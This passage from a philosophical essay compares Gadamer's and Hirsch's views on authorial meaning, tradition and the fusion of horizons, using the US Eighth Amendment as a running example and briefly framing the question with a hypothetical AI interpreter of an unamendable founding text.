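# Authorial meaning and tradition in interpretation: Gadamer, Hirsch and the fidelity of a permanent AI interpreter

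## What is in dispute when two readers both claim to be faithful to an old text?

Hermeneutics is the theory of understanding and interpretation. The word comes from Greek and has been in common use since the early seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* (2005). For a long time it referred to a practical skill. Theologians needed rules for reading scripture, jurists for statutes, and classicists for Greek and Latin texts. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, German philosophers widened the subject, first to all speech and writing and then to human understanding in general. The encyclopedia's current *Hermeneutics* entry therefore treats it as a philosophy of interpretation as well as an aid to other disciplines.

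A long dispute in the theory of interpretation concerns old texts that still matter to their readers. Two readers reach different conclusions about the same text, and each accuses the other of abandoning it. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) argued that people always understand a text from within the history of its effects, so its meaning goes beyond what its author had in mind. His main work appeared in German in 1960 and in English as Gadamer (1975), *Truth and Method*. The American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch answered that an interpretation can be correct or incorrect only if there is a standard to measure it against, and that this standard must be what the author meant. Neither man thought that readers may do as they like with a text, which is a good part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

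For example, the Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1791 and still in force, bans excessive bail, excessive fines and "cruel and unusual punishments". It neither lists such punishments nor defines either adjective. Congress sent the amendment to the states for approval in September 1789. Seven months later, on 30 April 1790, the same Congress passed a federal criminal statute. It allowed up to 39 stripes of the whip for stealing or falsifying court records, and the same number, given in public, for larceny on federal territory or the high seas. Perjurers had to stand in the pillory for an hour, in addition to a fine and a prison term. The penalty for treason, murder, piracy and forging federal securities was death, and in murder cases the court could hand the body to a surgeon for dissection.

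Execution by nitrogen gas was unknown then. The condemned person breathes nitrogen through a mask and dies from lack of oxygen. Chemists had isolated the gas in 1772, but no government executed anyone with it until Alabama did in January 2024. A reader of the clause today therefore has to deal with one punishment that Congress was ordering while the states were considering the ban, and another that nobody involved could have had in mind.

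### The circle of part and whole

Students of interpretation noticed early that reading even a short text involves guesswork. In "The prisoner read his sentence twice and corrected the spelling," most readers decide by the fifth word that the "sentence" is a punishment, since prisoners usually have one. The ending suggests instead that it is a string of words, and that "his" means he wrote it rather than received it. A reader could still insist that the prisoner was correcting the court's paperwork, and only the surrounding story would settle which reading is right.

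This is the hermeneutic circle. Inwood (1998) writes in *Hermeneutics* that we cannot understand a whole unless we understand its parts, or the parts unless we understand the whole. The circle also widens, since the sentence belongs to a story, the story to its author's other writings, and those to a language and a period. Spinoza applied the idea to the Bible in 1670, and in 1808 the classicist Friedrich Ast extended it to the relation between a text and its whole culture. A reader of the punishments clause faces the same circle with the word "unusual", which might mean rare, new, or contrary to long custom. Only the phrase, the amendment and the English of the time can narrow down the meaning.

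A reader does not need a finished understanding of the whole text to begin, only a rough one that can be improved. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834) therefore advised reading the whole text through quickly before working closely on any part, and expecting each reading to prepare you better for the next.

### Schleiermacher and Heidegger

Schleiermacher, who lectured on the subject from 1805, wanted one general theory of interpretation in place of separate rulebooks for scripture, law and the classics. His *Hermeneutics and Criticism*, published from his notes and lectures in 1838, describes understanding as the reverse of speaking. A speaker goes from a thought to words, and an interpreter works back from the words to reconstruct the thought. This takes work on the language (what the words could mean in the author's time) and on the person (how this thought arose in this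 life), and a strict interpreter assumes that misunderstanding is the default. Schleiermacher's often-quoted formula sets the task of understanding an utterance "at first just as well and then better than its author". "Better" here means more explicitly, not with greater knowledge of the topic. An interpreter has no direct access to the author's mind and so has to spell out much that the author did without noticing. Gadamer compares the learner of a foreign language, who becomes conscious of grammatical rules that a native writer simply followed. For Schleiermacher the task is endless, because the language and the life behind an utterance are themselves unlimited.

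Martin Heidegger, who taught Gadamer at Marburg in the 1920s, argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people see a door as a door from the start, because they already know their way around a world with doors in it. They do not perceive a bare object first and add the meaning afterwards. Every interpretation likewise starts from what the interpreter already has: some prior grasp of the matter, an angle of approach and a stock of concepts. When textual scholars appeal to what "stands there" on the page, they are in the first instance appealing to their own unexamined assumptions. (In the example above, the reader first took the "sentence" to be a punishment because they already knew about courts and prisons.) There is therefore a second circle beneath the one between part and whole, because understanding something requires having already understood it in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of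 Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* gives the example of a painting, which a viewer must already take as something, if only as marks on canvas, before anything about it can be puzzling. Heidegger did not regard the circle as a flaw to be removed. He wrote that the decisive thing is "to come into it in the right way", by working out one's advance ideas from the things themselves instead of accepting "fancies and popular conceptions".

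### Three things a reader could be faithful to

Readers who claim to be faithful to a text may be faithful to different things. Suppose a woman wrote down a cake recipe in 1920 with the instruction to bake it "in a moderate oven". Her stove ran hot, so the setting she meant by "moderate" was hotter than the 180 degrees Celsius or so that other cooks of the day would have understood. Her great-grandson wants to know what temperature to use in his fan oven, which cooks faster at the same temperature. He could try to recover what she meant, go by what the phrase meant to cooks in 1920, or work out how to apply the instruction to an oven like his. Whichever he chooses, he can plausibly say that he is following the recipe.

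The same three candidates exist for a constitution. One is authorial meaning, what the author meant to convey by the words. To find it for the punishments clause, a reader would look to drafts, letters and records of debate, but a legislature is many people, who may not all have meant the same thing.

Another is public meaning, which is what competent readers at the time of adoption would have taken the words to say. The evidence for it comes from dictionaries, earlier laws, and ordinary usage in newspapers and sermons. Public meaning is usually close to authorial meaning, because people who want to be understood use words as others do. But the two can differ, as in the hot stove example. Gadamer reports that Johann Martin Chladenius, who published a theory of interpretation in 1742, reasoned that people cannot be aware of everything, so their words may mean something they did not intend.

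Schleiermacher tied a text's public meaning closely to its author's meaning without quite equating them. His first rule for the linguistic side of interpretation is that only the language shared by the author and the original audience may settle what is unclear in an utterance. But he also held that knowing the author's own command of the language gives a more definite result than standing in the original readers' place, since those readers had to put themselves in the author's place too. For him, readers use the shared language to understand the author's thought. Gadamer distinguishes the two less strictly when he describes the ordinary discipline of reading. He writes that we take it as our task to understand a text from the usage "of the time or of the author", two kinds of usage that a lawyer might need to keep apart.

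The third candidate is what the text says to those it now binds. A judge with a prisoner in the dock has to decide about this punishment, today, and so would also want to consider present practice, what doctors now know about pain, and how earlier courts have applied the words. This way of reading may look like mere updating, but it can claim a respectable precedent in an older use of Schleiermacher's saying. Kant and Fichte had both spoken of understanding an author better than he understood himself, and Gadamer says they meant something different by it. They meant that a person who thinks the subject through more clearly than the author did can draw out insights the author would have shared, had his own thinking been clear enough. Someone who understands cruelty better than the drafters did might therefore claim to understand their clause better too. Gadamer adds that people still often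 use the formula to license arbitrary interpretations, which is a clear danger here. He and Hirsch disagree, as one of their main points of dispute, about whether this third candidate belongs to a text's meaning at all or is something a reader does with the meaning afterwards.

Many disputes about old texts are ordinary disagreements about evidence. Two historians who both want to know what the drafters meant may disagree about a letter, and a second letter might settle the matter. The dispute becomes philosophical when more evidence can't settle it. Two readers can agree on every line of the statute of 1790, down to the number of lashes, and still disagree about what the clause forbids, because one takes the statute as proof of what the words mean and the other takes it as a record of what people at the time believed the words covered. They disagree about what makes a reading of the clause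 correct.

### How understanding comes about, and what makes it correct

It is easy to confuse the question of how a reader comes to understand a text at all with the question of what makes an interpretation correct. The first calls for a description, perhaps a psychological or historical one, while the second calls for a standard. Suppose a judge first began to think hard about flogging because of a novel about the navy. The novel helps explain how she arrived at her reading of the clause, but it doesn't settle whether that reading is right. A colleague who reached the same reading through years in the archives would be exactly as right or wrong as she is.

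Heidegger's claim about prior understanding is mainly about how understanding comes about. Inwood raises the worry that if we inevitably bring presuppositions to what we interpret, any interpretation may be arbitrary, or at least endlessly revisable. Arbitrariness does not follow directly. Everyone reads a number plate with eyes and habits that have a history, and some people still read it wrongly. The fact that all readers start from assumptions would show that no reading is better than another only if nothing in the text could ever change those assumptions. The prisoner's sentence is slight evidence that a text can change them, since most people change their minds by the end of it.

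The reverse confusion also occurs. A person may hold that the correct interpretation is the one that matches the author's thought, and conclude that a good interpreter must have an empty mind or a reliable method. Schleiermacher held this view of correctness without drawing either conclusion. He thought that no rules of interpretation could guarantee their own correct application, so he called interpretation an art and said that it takes talent. A standard can be definite even when the way to meet it is uncertain, just as there is a fact about who wrote an anonymous letter even if nobody can find out.

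Still, the two questions are connected. If all understanding begins from the reader's own situation, nobody could use a standard that required readers to step out of their situation altogether. And Gadamer sometimes answers both questions in a single sentence, as when he writes that the only "objectivity" in reading is the confirmation of an advance meaning "in its being worked out". That describes what careful readers do. Hirsch's objection concerns whether it also gives them a standard by which a reading could hold up as it is worked out and still be wrong.

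Both questions would be pressing for a permanent AI interpreter, an AI system with lasting final authority to apply a founding text, such as a constitution or an institution's charter, that nobody can amend. The people under such a system could not overrule its readings or change the text, so they would have a strong interest in knowing what it meant by claiming to have stayed faithful.

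## Why does Gadamer hold that all understanding happens within an effective history?

Gadamer explains how readers come to understand a text in the middle chapters of *Truth and Method*. He does not number his argument, but it has roughly six steps:

1. A reader begins with an expectation of what the text will mean, and revises it along the way.
2. The expectation comes from prejudices, most of which the reader did not choose.
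3. The thinkers of the Enlightenment wanted people to get rid of all their prejudices, but this demand was itself a prejudice.
4. A person can have good reasons for accepting an authority or a tradition.
5. The earlier reception of a text has already settled much of what a later reader finds worth asking about it.
6. Readers can become aware of this influence, but never completely.

Gadamer concludes that all understanding happens within an effective history, meaning that a text's past reception shapes every later understanding of it. He thinks this is true even of readers who know nothing about that reception.

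### What readers expect of a text

The idea that readers begin with an expectation comes from Heidegger. Gadamer adds an account of how they find out that the expectation was wrong. People normally assume that others use words as they do, until something in the text makes no sense or doesn't mean what they expected.

Gadamer holds that readers expect a text to be coherent and what it says to be true. He calls this expectation the fore-conception of completeness, and his example is a letter. Suppose a friend writes from abroad that the river has flooded and the bridge is closed. The recipient learns that the bridge is closed, not merely that the friend believes it is, because the friend was there. If the friend wrote that a giant had carried the bridge away, the recipient would wonder about the friend instead.

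Gadamer thinks people reading old texts look to the writer's personality or period for an explanation only when they cannot accept what the writer says. On this view, someone who asks only what Americans of 1791 believed about cruelty has given up on learning anything about cruelty from them.

The assumption is only a starting point, and it fits some texts badly. Gadamer makes an exception for writing in disguise, such as a novel about real people under false names. Laws are also a poor fit. A ban is neither true nor false, and legislators sometimes agree on a form of words because they disagree about what it should mean. A reader of the punishments clause can assume at most that the rule has a sensible point.

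Expecting a text to be true also carries a risk. Forster, in *Gadamer's Hermeneutics*, recalls that earlier German theorists, such as Johann Gottfried Herder in the eighteenth century and later Schleiermacher, warned that it tempts readers to read their own beliefs into the text. Dostal (2021), in *Gadamer's Herderian Critics*, discusses Forster and Kristin Gjesdal, who both prefer the more methodical approach of these predecessors. For example, a modern admirer of the First Congress who is sure that whipping is cruel might persuade himself that its members secretly thought so too. Still, the recipient of the letter would not have found the giant odd without first trying to read the letter as news.

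### Prejudices that may be true

Gadamer uses "prejudice" to mean a judgment that someone makes before examining everything that bears on it. German lawyers used the word *Vorurteil* for a provisional verdict that a court gave before its final one, and such a verdict may turn out to be right. People pick up prejudices from their family, society and state long before they start examining themselves, so they cannot sort the helpful ones from the misleading ones in advance.

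Part of Gadamer's evidence is that even the best historians' work reflects the period in which they wrote. In a letter to the Italian legal historian Emilio Betti, he pointed out that anyone who reads a classic essay by Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian of Rome, can tell at once when he wrote it. If a master of historical method could not keep the prejudices of his time out of his work, presumably nobody can. This is persuasive evidence that historians are influenced by their time, but Mommsen may have been a typical German liberal of his day and still right about most of what happened in Rome.

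Enlightenment thinkers wanted to test inherited beliefs by reason, and most had little use for the idea of a true prejudice. They traced prejudices to haste and deference to authority. Descartes offered a method against haste, and Kant told people to have the courage to use their own understanding. Gadamer replies that the Enlightenment had a basic prejudice of its own, "the prejudice against prejudice itself", which its thinkers adopted without examining whether anyone could live by it. Descartes did not manage to live by it, since he left morality out of his plan to rebuild all knowledge from the ground up and made do with a provisional moral code. As *The Historical Situation of Thought as a Hermeneutic Principle* points out, people still celebrate thinkers who break free of the dogmas of the past, but they also readily accept that nobody understands anything in a historical vacuum.

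Gadamer calls the demand to examine every belief a prejudice, but that does not refute it, because on his own definition a prejudice may be true. His argument has to be that nobody could meet the demand. Anyone who examines one belief must meanwhile rely on others, and on a language they did not invent. This seems to rule out examining every belief at once, but people can still examine any particular one.

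Gadamer then argues that relying on others need not be a failure of reason. For Gadamer, authority rests on recognizing that another person knows more or judges better. A patient who takes a doctor's advice without being able to check it is still using their reason if they have grounds to think the doctor competent. It must also be possible in principle to find out that the doctor was right. Gadamer therefore rejects the slogan that the party is always right, because it protects leaders from criticism that might be true.

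The authority of tradition is harder to justify than a doctor's, because there is no one whose competence we could check. Gadamer answers that traditions last only if people affirm them and look after them, which he regards as an inconspicuous use of reason. He says this happens even in revolutions, which preserve far more than anyone realises. For example, Americans who had recently fought a war against the British Crown took the wording of the punishments clause almost unchanged from the English Bill of Rights of 1689. But people have also looked after bad traditions for centuries, so Gadamer has shown only that accepting a tradition can be reasonable, not that it usually is.

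Luft (2008), in *The Subjectivity of Effective History and the Suppressed Husserlian Elements*, argues against Gadamer that if history shapes people from a background that nobody can make transparent, they end up having to trust it as a last authority. Luft would rather say that people make history and are at least potentially responsible for what they do. Some of Gadamer's lines invite this criticism, above all "history does not belong to us; we belong to it". But his account of the doctor counts against it, because there he makes trust depend on claims that someone could check.

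### The influence of earlier readers

Gadamer holds that a work's earlier reception influences in advance both what every reader thinks worth asking and what they take themselves to be investigating. Scholars had long written histories of how great painters and poets were received, usually to supplement the study of the work itself, but his claim also covers readers who never open such a book. He compares historians who put all their trust in method to people who treat statistics as self-explanatory. The figures may be accurate, but somebody chose which question to answer with them.

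The law on executions is a clear example. A lawyer who challenges execution by nitrogen today will soon ask whether the client can name a less painful method that the state could readily use. The Eighth Amendment does not mention alternatives. The question comes from Supreme Court decisions since 2008, and it now seems obvious. Kenneth Smith, the first person executed with nitrogen, had earlier proposed that method as an alternative to lethal injection.

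Gadamer thought the same was true of subjects that seem remote from the historian's own past. In 1965 he gave the example of the North American "Eskimo" tribes, a term now outdated. Their history does not depend on whether they ever affected Europe. But he predicted that in fifty or a hundred years, readers would find the histories written in the 1960s outdated, and would see that historians then had read the sources with different questions and prejudices.

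Gadamer calls the reader's side of this "historically effected consciousness". He deliberately uses the term for both a mind that history has formed and that mind's awareness of having been formed. The awareness is always partial, because people examine their own situation from inside it. Gadamer denies that any amount of reflection could reach the final stage Hegel imagined, at which history would become completely transparent to itself. He accepts that his own thinking has the same limit, and *Is Philosophical Hermeneutics Self-Refuting?* defends him against the objection that he thereby claims to know an unconditional truth.

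### How a prejudice comes to light

If readers cannot see all their prejudices, they need some way of noticing the ones that matter. Gadamer says that readers cannot become aware of a prejudice until something provokes it, as an encounter with an old text can. Suppose a reader finds it so obvious that whipping is cruel that she has never thought of this as a judgment. She then learns that Congress prescribed whipping in the statute of 1790. She may be wrong about whipping, or Congress may have been, or "cruel" may have meant something different to its members. On Gadamer's account, she puts her own view at risk by treating what they thought as something that could count against it, but she does not simply adopt their view.

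Gadamer thinks distance in time helps people understand a work, whereas many nineteenth-century historians had seen it as a gulf they had to cross by thinking their way into the spirit of an earlier age. He says people judge the art of their own day badly because they share too many of its assumptions to notice them, and a topical work can seem better than it is. Once the work's connections with the present have faded, people can see more easily what is in it. Limited and local prejudices die away, while those that help people understand the work become clearer. New sources of understanding also keep appearing, so the process has no end.

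In the first edition Gadamer wrote that only distance in time could separate true prejudices from false ones. He later wrote that it "often" does, and added in a note that other kinds of distance work too. The change was wise, because people can sometimes see a difficulty without distance in time. Samuel Livermore, a congressman from New Hampshire, saw the one about whipping in August 1789, while the House was still debating the clause. He said that villains often deserve whipping, and asked whether the ban would prevent it in future because it was cruel.

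Mistakes can also become entrenched over time. For centuries, most readers accepted the Donation of Constantine, a forged decree in which the emperor supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire. The scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it in 1440 by showing that its Latin was wrong for the fourth century. As Gadamer would predict, Valla had noticed something in the text that didn't fit his expectations. But he needed detailed knowledge of how Latin had changed, and living long after Constantine had not helped earlier readers who lacked that knowledge.

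### Description and advice

Gadamer insists that he was not trying to give readers a procedure, though the case of Valla might suggest that he should have. His subject, he writes, is "what happens to us over and above our wanting and doing". He does not ask historians to abandon their techniques or to add a chapter on reception to every book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as one about the limited role of method, not a rejection of it. He agrees with legal historians that they have ways of avoiding mistakes, and says his own interest begins once they have avoided them.

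Betti objected that Gadamer had described how people interpret but ignored what justifies their interpretations. Gadamer replied that Kant, too, had asked how knowledge in physics was possible without telling physicists how to do physics. The comparison holds only in part, because Kant could start from a science whose main results his readers accepted, whereas readers of a disputed text disagree about which interpretations succeed.

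In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer also advises readers to be aware of their own bias and to avoid assimilating the past too quickly to what they expect. This advice makes sense only if some people read better than others. But his description of effective history applies to every reader, so it can't be used to identify the better ones. Similarly, a judge who defends a ruling by saying that it comes out of a tradition gives no reason to prefer it, because the ruling she rejects also comes out of a tradition.

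### Can a later reader still recover a past meaning?

The six steps make a good case that every reader's history influences how they read. They do not show that later readers are unable to recover what a text meant to its author or its first readers. Gadamer encourages this stronger conclusion when he writes that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all", but other things he says are part of the reason it does not follow.

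An influence need not distort understanding. A birdwatcher may correctly recognise a wren because her grandfather taught her its song. Without his teaching, she would not have known what she was hearing. Gadamer holds that some prejudices are true, and a reader's inherited idea of what "unusual" meant in 1791 might be one of them.

The incompleteness of self-knowledge does not establish Gadamer's claim either. A proofreader can never be sure of having caught every misprint in a long book, yet many of its pages may have none. Similarly, a reader may always have some unnoticed prejudices, but none of them need affect how they read a particular sentence. Gadamer also argues that the idea of perfect historical knowledge makes no sense, since people in each period ask their own questions about the past. That may be so, but even if there will always be new questions about the punishments clause,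 some of the old ones may have final answers.

To reach the stronger conclusion, Gadamer would also have to show that, whenever people read a text from the past, some prejudice they can neither detect nor suspend changes what they take it to mean. Forster identifies much the same gap. He agrees with Gadamer that all understanding depends on prior understanding, and that this varies deeply from one period to another. But he rejects the assumption that the variation is "epistemically insurmountable", so that nobody could set aside their own outlook and grasp someone else's. He thinks people can do this through an imaginative ability that Herder called *Einfühlung*, or feeling one's way in.

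Forster also asks how Gadamer could know that people in the past had different outlooks if he could never get outside his own. Gadamer could reply that a person can tell that strangers are speaking a foreign language without understanding a word of it. But he claims to know much more than that past outlooks differed. His case for true prejudices relies on what *Vorurteil* meant to lawyers before the Enlightenment gave the word its negative sense, so he has apparently recovered a past meaning.

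The decipherment of Linear B is a more dramatic example. People in Greece and Crete stopped using this script around 1200 BC, and for about three thousand years nobody could read it, so there was almost no reception to influence anyone. The English architect Michael Ventris, who deciphered it in 1952, had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, but it turned out to be Greek. A newly excavated tablet then confirmed his results. It had a drawing of a tripod next to the word he read as "tripod", and pots with the right number of handles beside the words for "three-handled" and "four-handled". Ventris began with an expectation and revised it in light of the evidence, much as Gadamer describes, but he ended up knowing what the scribe had written. Gadamer more or less concedes this point, since he allows that scholars can conclusively decipher an inscription, though he counts such work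 as a minor part of the humanities.

The extra premise is therefore false for lists of pots, but it could still be true of a word like "cruel". To follow what the drafters were talking about, a reader has to rely on their own sense of cruelty, and there is no drawing beside the word to check it against. Letters, debates and the statute of 1790 provide some check. Gadamer's general argument cannot settle whether they provide enough, because that depends on the evidence for each text.

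One can also reach the stronger conclusion by arguing that there was never a finished meaning to recover. Weberman, in *The Relational Properties Approach*, reads Gadamer as holding that no text has a single correct interpretation. He argues for this on the ground that the thing people are trying to understand itself changes, since he thinks inescapable prejudices are not enough to establish it. The thing changes by gaining relational properties, which it has only in relation to something else. For example, the war that ended in 1918 became the first of two world wars only in 1939. If a text's meaning includes such properties, even an unprejudiced reader could not have found all of it in 1791, because some of it did not exist yet.

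This argument implies that a text has no original meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that prejudice puts the original meaning out of reach. Forster accuses Gadamer of using both arguments although they are inconsistent. Gadamer could perhaps reply that there is no fixed original meaning, and that nobody could know it even if there were. He would still have to explain why a text's later history is part of its meaning and not just a further fact about the text.

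## What is a fusion of horizons, and does it change what the text means?

Gadamer describes understanding as a fusion of horizons, in which the outlook behind an old text and the outlook of its present reader become one. He uses this image to connect the text's meaning with its later history. The image is puzzling because he also denies that the two horizons were ever separate.

### What a horizon is

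A horizon is everything someone can see or understand from a given standpoint. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it, used the word for the background against which things appear. For example, someone listening to a tune hears each note as following the last and leading somewhere, without paying attention to either. Moran (2011), in *Gadamer and Husserl on Horizon, Intersubjectivity, and the Life-World*, argues that Husserl influenced Gadamer more than people usually realise, and that the idea became more central in Gadamer's work than it may have been in Husserl's.

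A horizon limits what people see, but it also gives them a sense of proportion. Gadamer says that a person without one overrates whatever is nearest. For example, a reader who knows little about the period may find the 39 stripes in the statute of 1790 astonishingly harsh. A reader who knows that English courts of the time could hang a person for stealing goods worth five shillings from a shop will see that punishment differently, even if she still disapproves of whipping.

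### Entering a past situation

Gadamer accepts the nineteenth-century historians' rule that readers should try to see the past in its own terms, but he thinks it describes only part of the task. He compares a historian who stops there to an examiner in an oral exam, who asks about the French Revolution to find out what the candidate knows and so is unlikely to change their own mind about it because of the answers.

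The rule also suggests that a reader leaves one closed outlook and enters another. Gadamer calls this a "Robinson Crusoe dream" and says that a culture with a closed horizon is as artificial as Crusoe himself. Even Crusoe had English tools and a Bible from his ship. A horizon moves as a person moves. The First Congress took the punishments clause from a century-old document when it was amending a constitution whose preamble mentions "our Posterity". That posterity still lives with the institutions Congress set up. Gadamer concludes that past and present belong to one great, constantly moving horizon.

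This is a good reason to doubt that any age is isolated from the others, but it does not show that a past outlook had no definite content at a particular time. A river never stops moving, yet people can still record its height at a bridge on a certain morning. What "unusual" conveyed to readers in December 1791 may be just as definite, even though the language was changing.

For Gadamer, to put yourself in someone else's position, you have to imagine their situation but also bring yourself along. Suppose a reader tries to see whipping as a congressman of 1790 would have seen it. If she could forget everything that had happened since, she would simply have his opinions, with no outlook of her own from which to understand them. It helps her to know that long prison terms were only starting to replace physical punishments, so judges had fewer alternatives to whipping a thief. She is likely to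 notice this because she is used to prisons. She thereby rises to what Gadamer calls "a higher universality", which overcomes the limits of both outlooks. Here, that means she can see whipping and prison as two answers to the question of what to do with a thief.

### Why Gadamer calls it fusion

Older and newer ideas often combine without anyone noticing. Medieval painters gave the soldiers at the Crucifixion the armour of their own day, and most of these painters probably saw nothing odd about it. Readers who are aware of history can no longer do this unknowingly. Gadamer says they should bring out the tension between the text and the present instead of covering it up, which requires projecting a historical horizon distinct from their own. The contrast also brings a reader's own prejudices to light.

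But she does not keep the two apart. Projecting the past horizon is only "one phase in the process of understanding", and her present understanding overtakes it. Once she takes the congressman's view seriously as a view about punishment, it becomes part of her thinking, even if she rejects it. The German word for what happens to the projected horizon is *Aufhebung*, Hegel's term for cancelling something while preserving it within something larger.

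Gadamer asks why, if there were never two horizons, we don't simply speak of one horizon taking shape. He answers that the reader has to create the separation to understand the text in a historically aware way. Similarly, a woman with a Scottish mother and an Italian father may never have divided her habits into Scottish and Italian ones until a friend asks about them. She can then sort them and learn something from it while still living one life.

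This answer makes the image consistent, but it also makes the reader responsible for projecting the past horizon correctly. Gadamer warns against hasty assimilation, which implies that readers can project it badly. They therefore have something to get right, and Hirsch based an objection on this.

Other critics complain that fusion absorbs the other person's view instead of respecting its difference. Gadamer acknowledged in a note added to a later edition that readers are constantly in danger of "appropriating" the other person in this way. Mehmel replies to the critics that Gadamer's theory can avoid this if it properly distinguishes a dialogue with a person from a dialogue with a text, which Gadamer neglected to do. That is a fair defence of the theory as an account of conversation, but it gives less protection to the writers of old texts, because the members of the First Congress, unlike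 a living person, cannot say "that isn't what I meant".

### The question a text answers

Gadamer later describes fusion in terms of questions. He takes the idea from the English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), who held that people can understand a text only when they have understood the question it answers. The punishments clause has answered at least two questions. When the English Parliament adopted nearly the same words in 1689, it had just accused King James II of allowing "illegal and cruel punishments", and the question was what the king's courts must never do again. A century later, Americans were asking what would stop their new Congress from inventing cruel punishments. Someone who knew only the words might not realise that the clause restrained judges in England and lawmakers in America.

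Collingwood thought that historians should reconstruct the questions people had in mind, and he applied this method to actions as well as texts. His example was the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Historians can work out Admiral Nelson's plan from the course of the battle because it succeeded, but they cannot recover his opponent's plan this way because it failed. Gadamer objects that events rarely go according to anyone's plan. He prefers Tolstoy's account in *War and Peace* of General Kutuzov, who sleeps through a council of war while the strategists calculate every possibility.

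Gadamer thinks the same is true of texts. The question an author meant to answer may differ from the one the text actually answers, and Gadamer says a reader should normally be concerned with the second. A restaurant owner who puts up a "No dogs" sign may only have wanted to keep the floor clean, but the sign also answers the question of a customer with a dog allergy who wonders whether it is safe to eat there.

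On Gadamer's account, the reader cannot stop at reconstructing an old question, because the text also puts a question to her, in the sense that something in it perplexes her and makes her ask about the subject for herself. The old question then merges with her own. Gadamer writes, "To understand a question means to ask it." If she seriously asks what Congress wanted to rule out, she will soon be asking what a government should never do to a prisoner.

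This is too strong, as his own example shows. He says that the question of how to build a perpetual motion machine is dead, and that people today understand it only in an "inauthentic" sense, by understanding why others once asked it. But a patent examiner who rejects such a machine may understand exactly what the inventor was trying to do. People can understand a question they regard as closed, so a lawyer should also be able to understand what worried Americans in 1789 without sharing the worry. Merging the two questions may well deepen thought about punishment, but it is not necessary for understanding the earlier one.

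### Translation as a model

Translation is Gadamer's clearest illustration of how a reader contributes to what they understand. A translator may not falsify the original, but cannot simply reproduce it either. To bring out one feature, they must play down another. They must also decide what to say where the original is unclear, which is why Gadamer says that a serious translation is "at once clearer and flatter than the original". He grants that a translation occasionally gains something, and mentions the new vigour of Baudelaire's *Les Fleurs du mal* in the German version by the poet Stefan George.

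The word "unusual" in the punishments clause has three possible senses. A translator working in a language with a separate word for each would have to choose one. The translation would be clearer than the English but would lose two of the possible meanings. Gadamer thinks this differs only in degree from what every reader does, since people have to put what they read into terms they can use.

Translation supports Gadamer's claim that interpretation involves choices, but it gives no reason to think that the original acquires a new meaning whenever someone translates it. Two good translations of a poem can differ without the poem having changed, and a bilingual reader can compare each of them with the original. Gadamer also says that people can learn a foreign language, even a dead one, so well that they think in it and no longer translate. He regards this as only a precondition for understanding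 what someone says about a subject, but it is still an important concession, because it means that readers are not always confined to the language they started with.

### Two readings of Gadamer's claim

Gadamer nevertheless writes that a text's meaning goes beyond its author "not just occasionally but always", and adds that people understand in a different way if they understand at all. These are separate claims. The cake recipe's "moderate oven" may already have meant something other than what its author had in mind when she wrote it, and that meaning need not have changed since. People may also understand a text differently in every century because they notice different things in it.

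Gadamer can be read in a weak or a strong way. On the weak reading, the text's meaning is already there, and readers in each period find and emphasize different parts of it. On the strong reading, the reader's situation partly determines the meaning itself, so there was no complete meaning for earlier readers to find.

Several passages favour the weak reading. Gadamer says that distance in time lets a text's true meaning emerge, and that each later understanding is the experience of an "aspect" of the thing itself. Similarly, someone who walks round a statue sees new sides of it that were already there. Gadamer also says that however differently people understand a text, "it is still the same text", and that the meaning of something written is "fundamentally identifiable and repeatable".

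Other passages are hard to read this way. Gadamer writes that the real meaning of a text is "always co-determined" by the interpreter's historical situation. He describes the author's meaning and the original reader's understanding as "only an empty space" that people fill from time to time. He also calls "meaning-in-itself" a dogma, a few lines after the remark about aspects. Uzunova (2018), in *The Chimeric Balance in the Hermeneutics of Hans-Georg Gadamer*, argues that Gadamer never achieves the balance he wants between objectivism and relativism, because his account of understanding relies on objectivist elements that contradict what he says about meaning.

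On balance, the strong reading fits Gadamer's words better. Someone who holds it can agree that the text stays the same, since a text may keep its wording while its meaning changes. The line about repeatable meaning is the best evidence for the weak reading, but Gadamer immediately adds that he does not mean repetition in the strict sense, because understanding is "the sharing of a present meaning". He may have held an intermediate view. He says that every way of understanding a work realises one of its historical possibilities, and he compares interpretation with performance. A script allows many productions, each realising some of its possibilities. It also rules some out, such as a *Hamlet* without the prince, though a director might cut the ghost and still be staging the play.

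### Arguments for the strong reading

Lafont (2007), in *Meaning and Interpretation*, reconstructs one argument for the strong claim. On this argument, a reader cannot tell what an author meant without working out what the author was talking about, and for this she has to use her own beliefs about the subject. When a passage is unclear, she chooses the interpretation that seems most plausible to her. If she sees how the author could be right, she can no longer separate the author's view from her own. Lafont takes this to be what Gadamer means by a fusion of horizons.

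Lafont contrasts this with the milder view of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom also denies that the author has the last word on a text's meaning, but he thinks an interpreter can accurately report what an author meant to claim and separately consider what actually follows from it. Gadamer denies that anyone could do the first without the second. Lafont is convinced only that interpreters have to consider whether what they read is true. She warns that interpreters who look for as much agreement as possible may attribute their own views to the author.

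Old medical books suggest that Brandom is right about this. Benjamin Rush treated yellow fever in Philadelphia in 1793 by draining large amounts of his patients' blood. Historians use what they know about the disease to recognise what Rush was describing. They can then report that he expected bleeding to cure it, although they think he was wrong. Their beliefs help them find out what he meant but don't become part of his meaning.

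Another of Gadamer's arguments applies to public meaning as well as authorial meaning. Writers address people they will never meet, so he asks where anyone could draw the line between a text's original readers and its later ones. This is a reasonable question about a constitution meant for posterity. But even if the line is blurred, some readers are clearly not original readers. And a message doesn't have to change because its author intended it for later generations. People write wills for their heirs, but most don't intend the heirs to help determine what the wills mean.

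Weberman's defence of the strong reading relies instead on the new relations that a text acquires over time. The Constitution, for instance, is now related to two centuries of court cases. He argues that such relations are part of what readers are trying to understand, because people rarely read Shakespeare or the sociologist Max Weber just to reconstruct what the author was thinking. They want to understand what the author was writing about. The relations are also facts that anyone can check, so they are "relative to the interpreter's position, but not simply up to the interpreter".

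That is a good answer to the charge that anything goes on the strong reading, but it is less successful at showing that the relations are part of the meaning. People may buy a house mainly for the view, but the view is not part of the house. Similarly, the way lawyers now cite the punishments clause in cases about nitrogen may be what interests people most about the clause without being part of its meaning.

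### The same text, centuries apart

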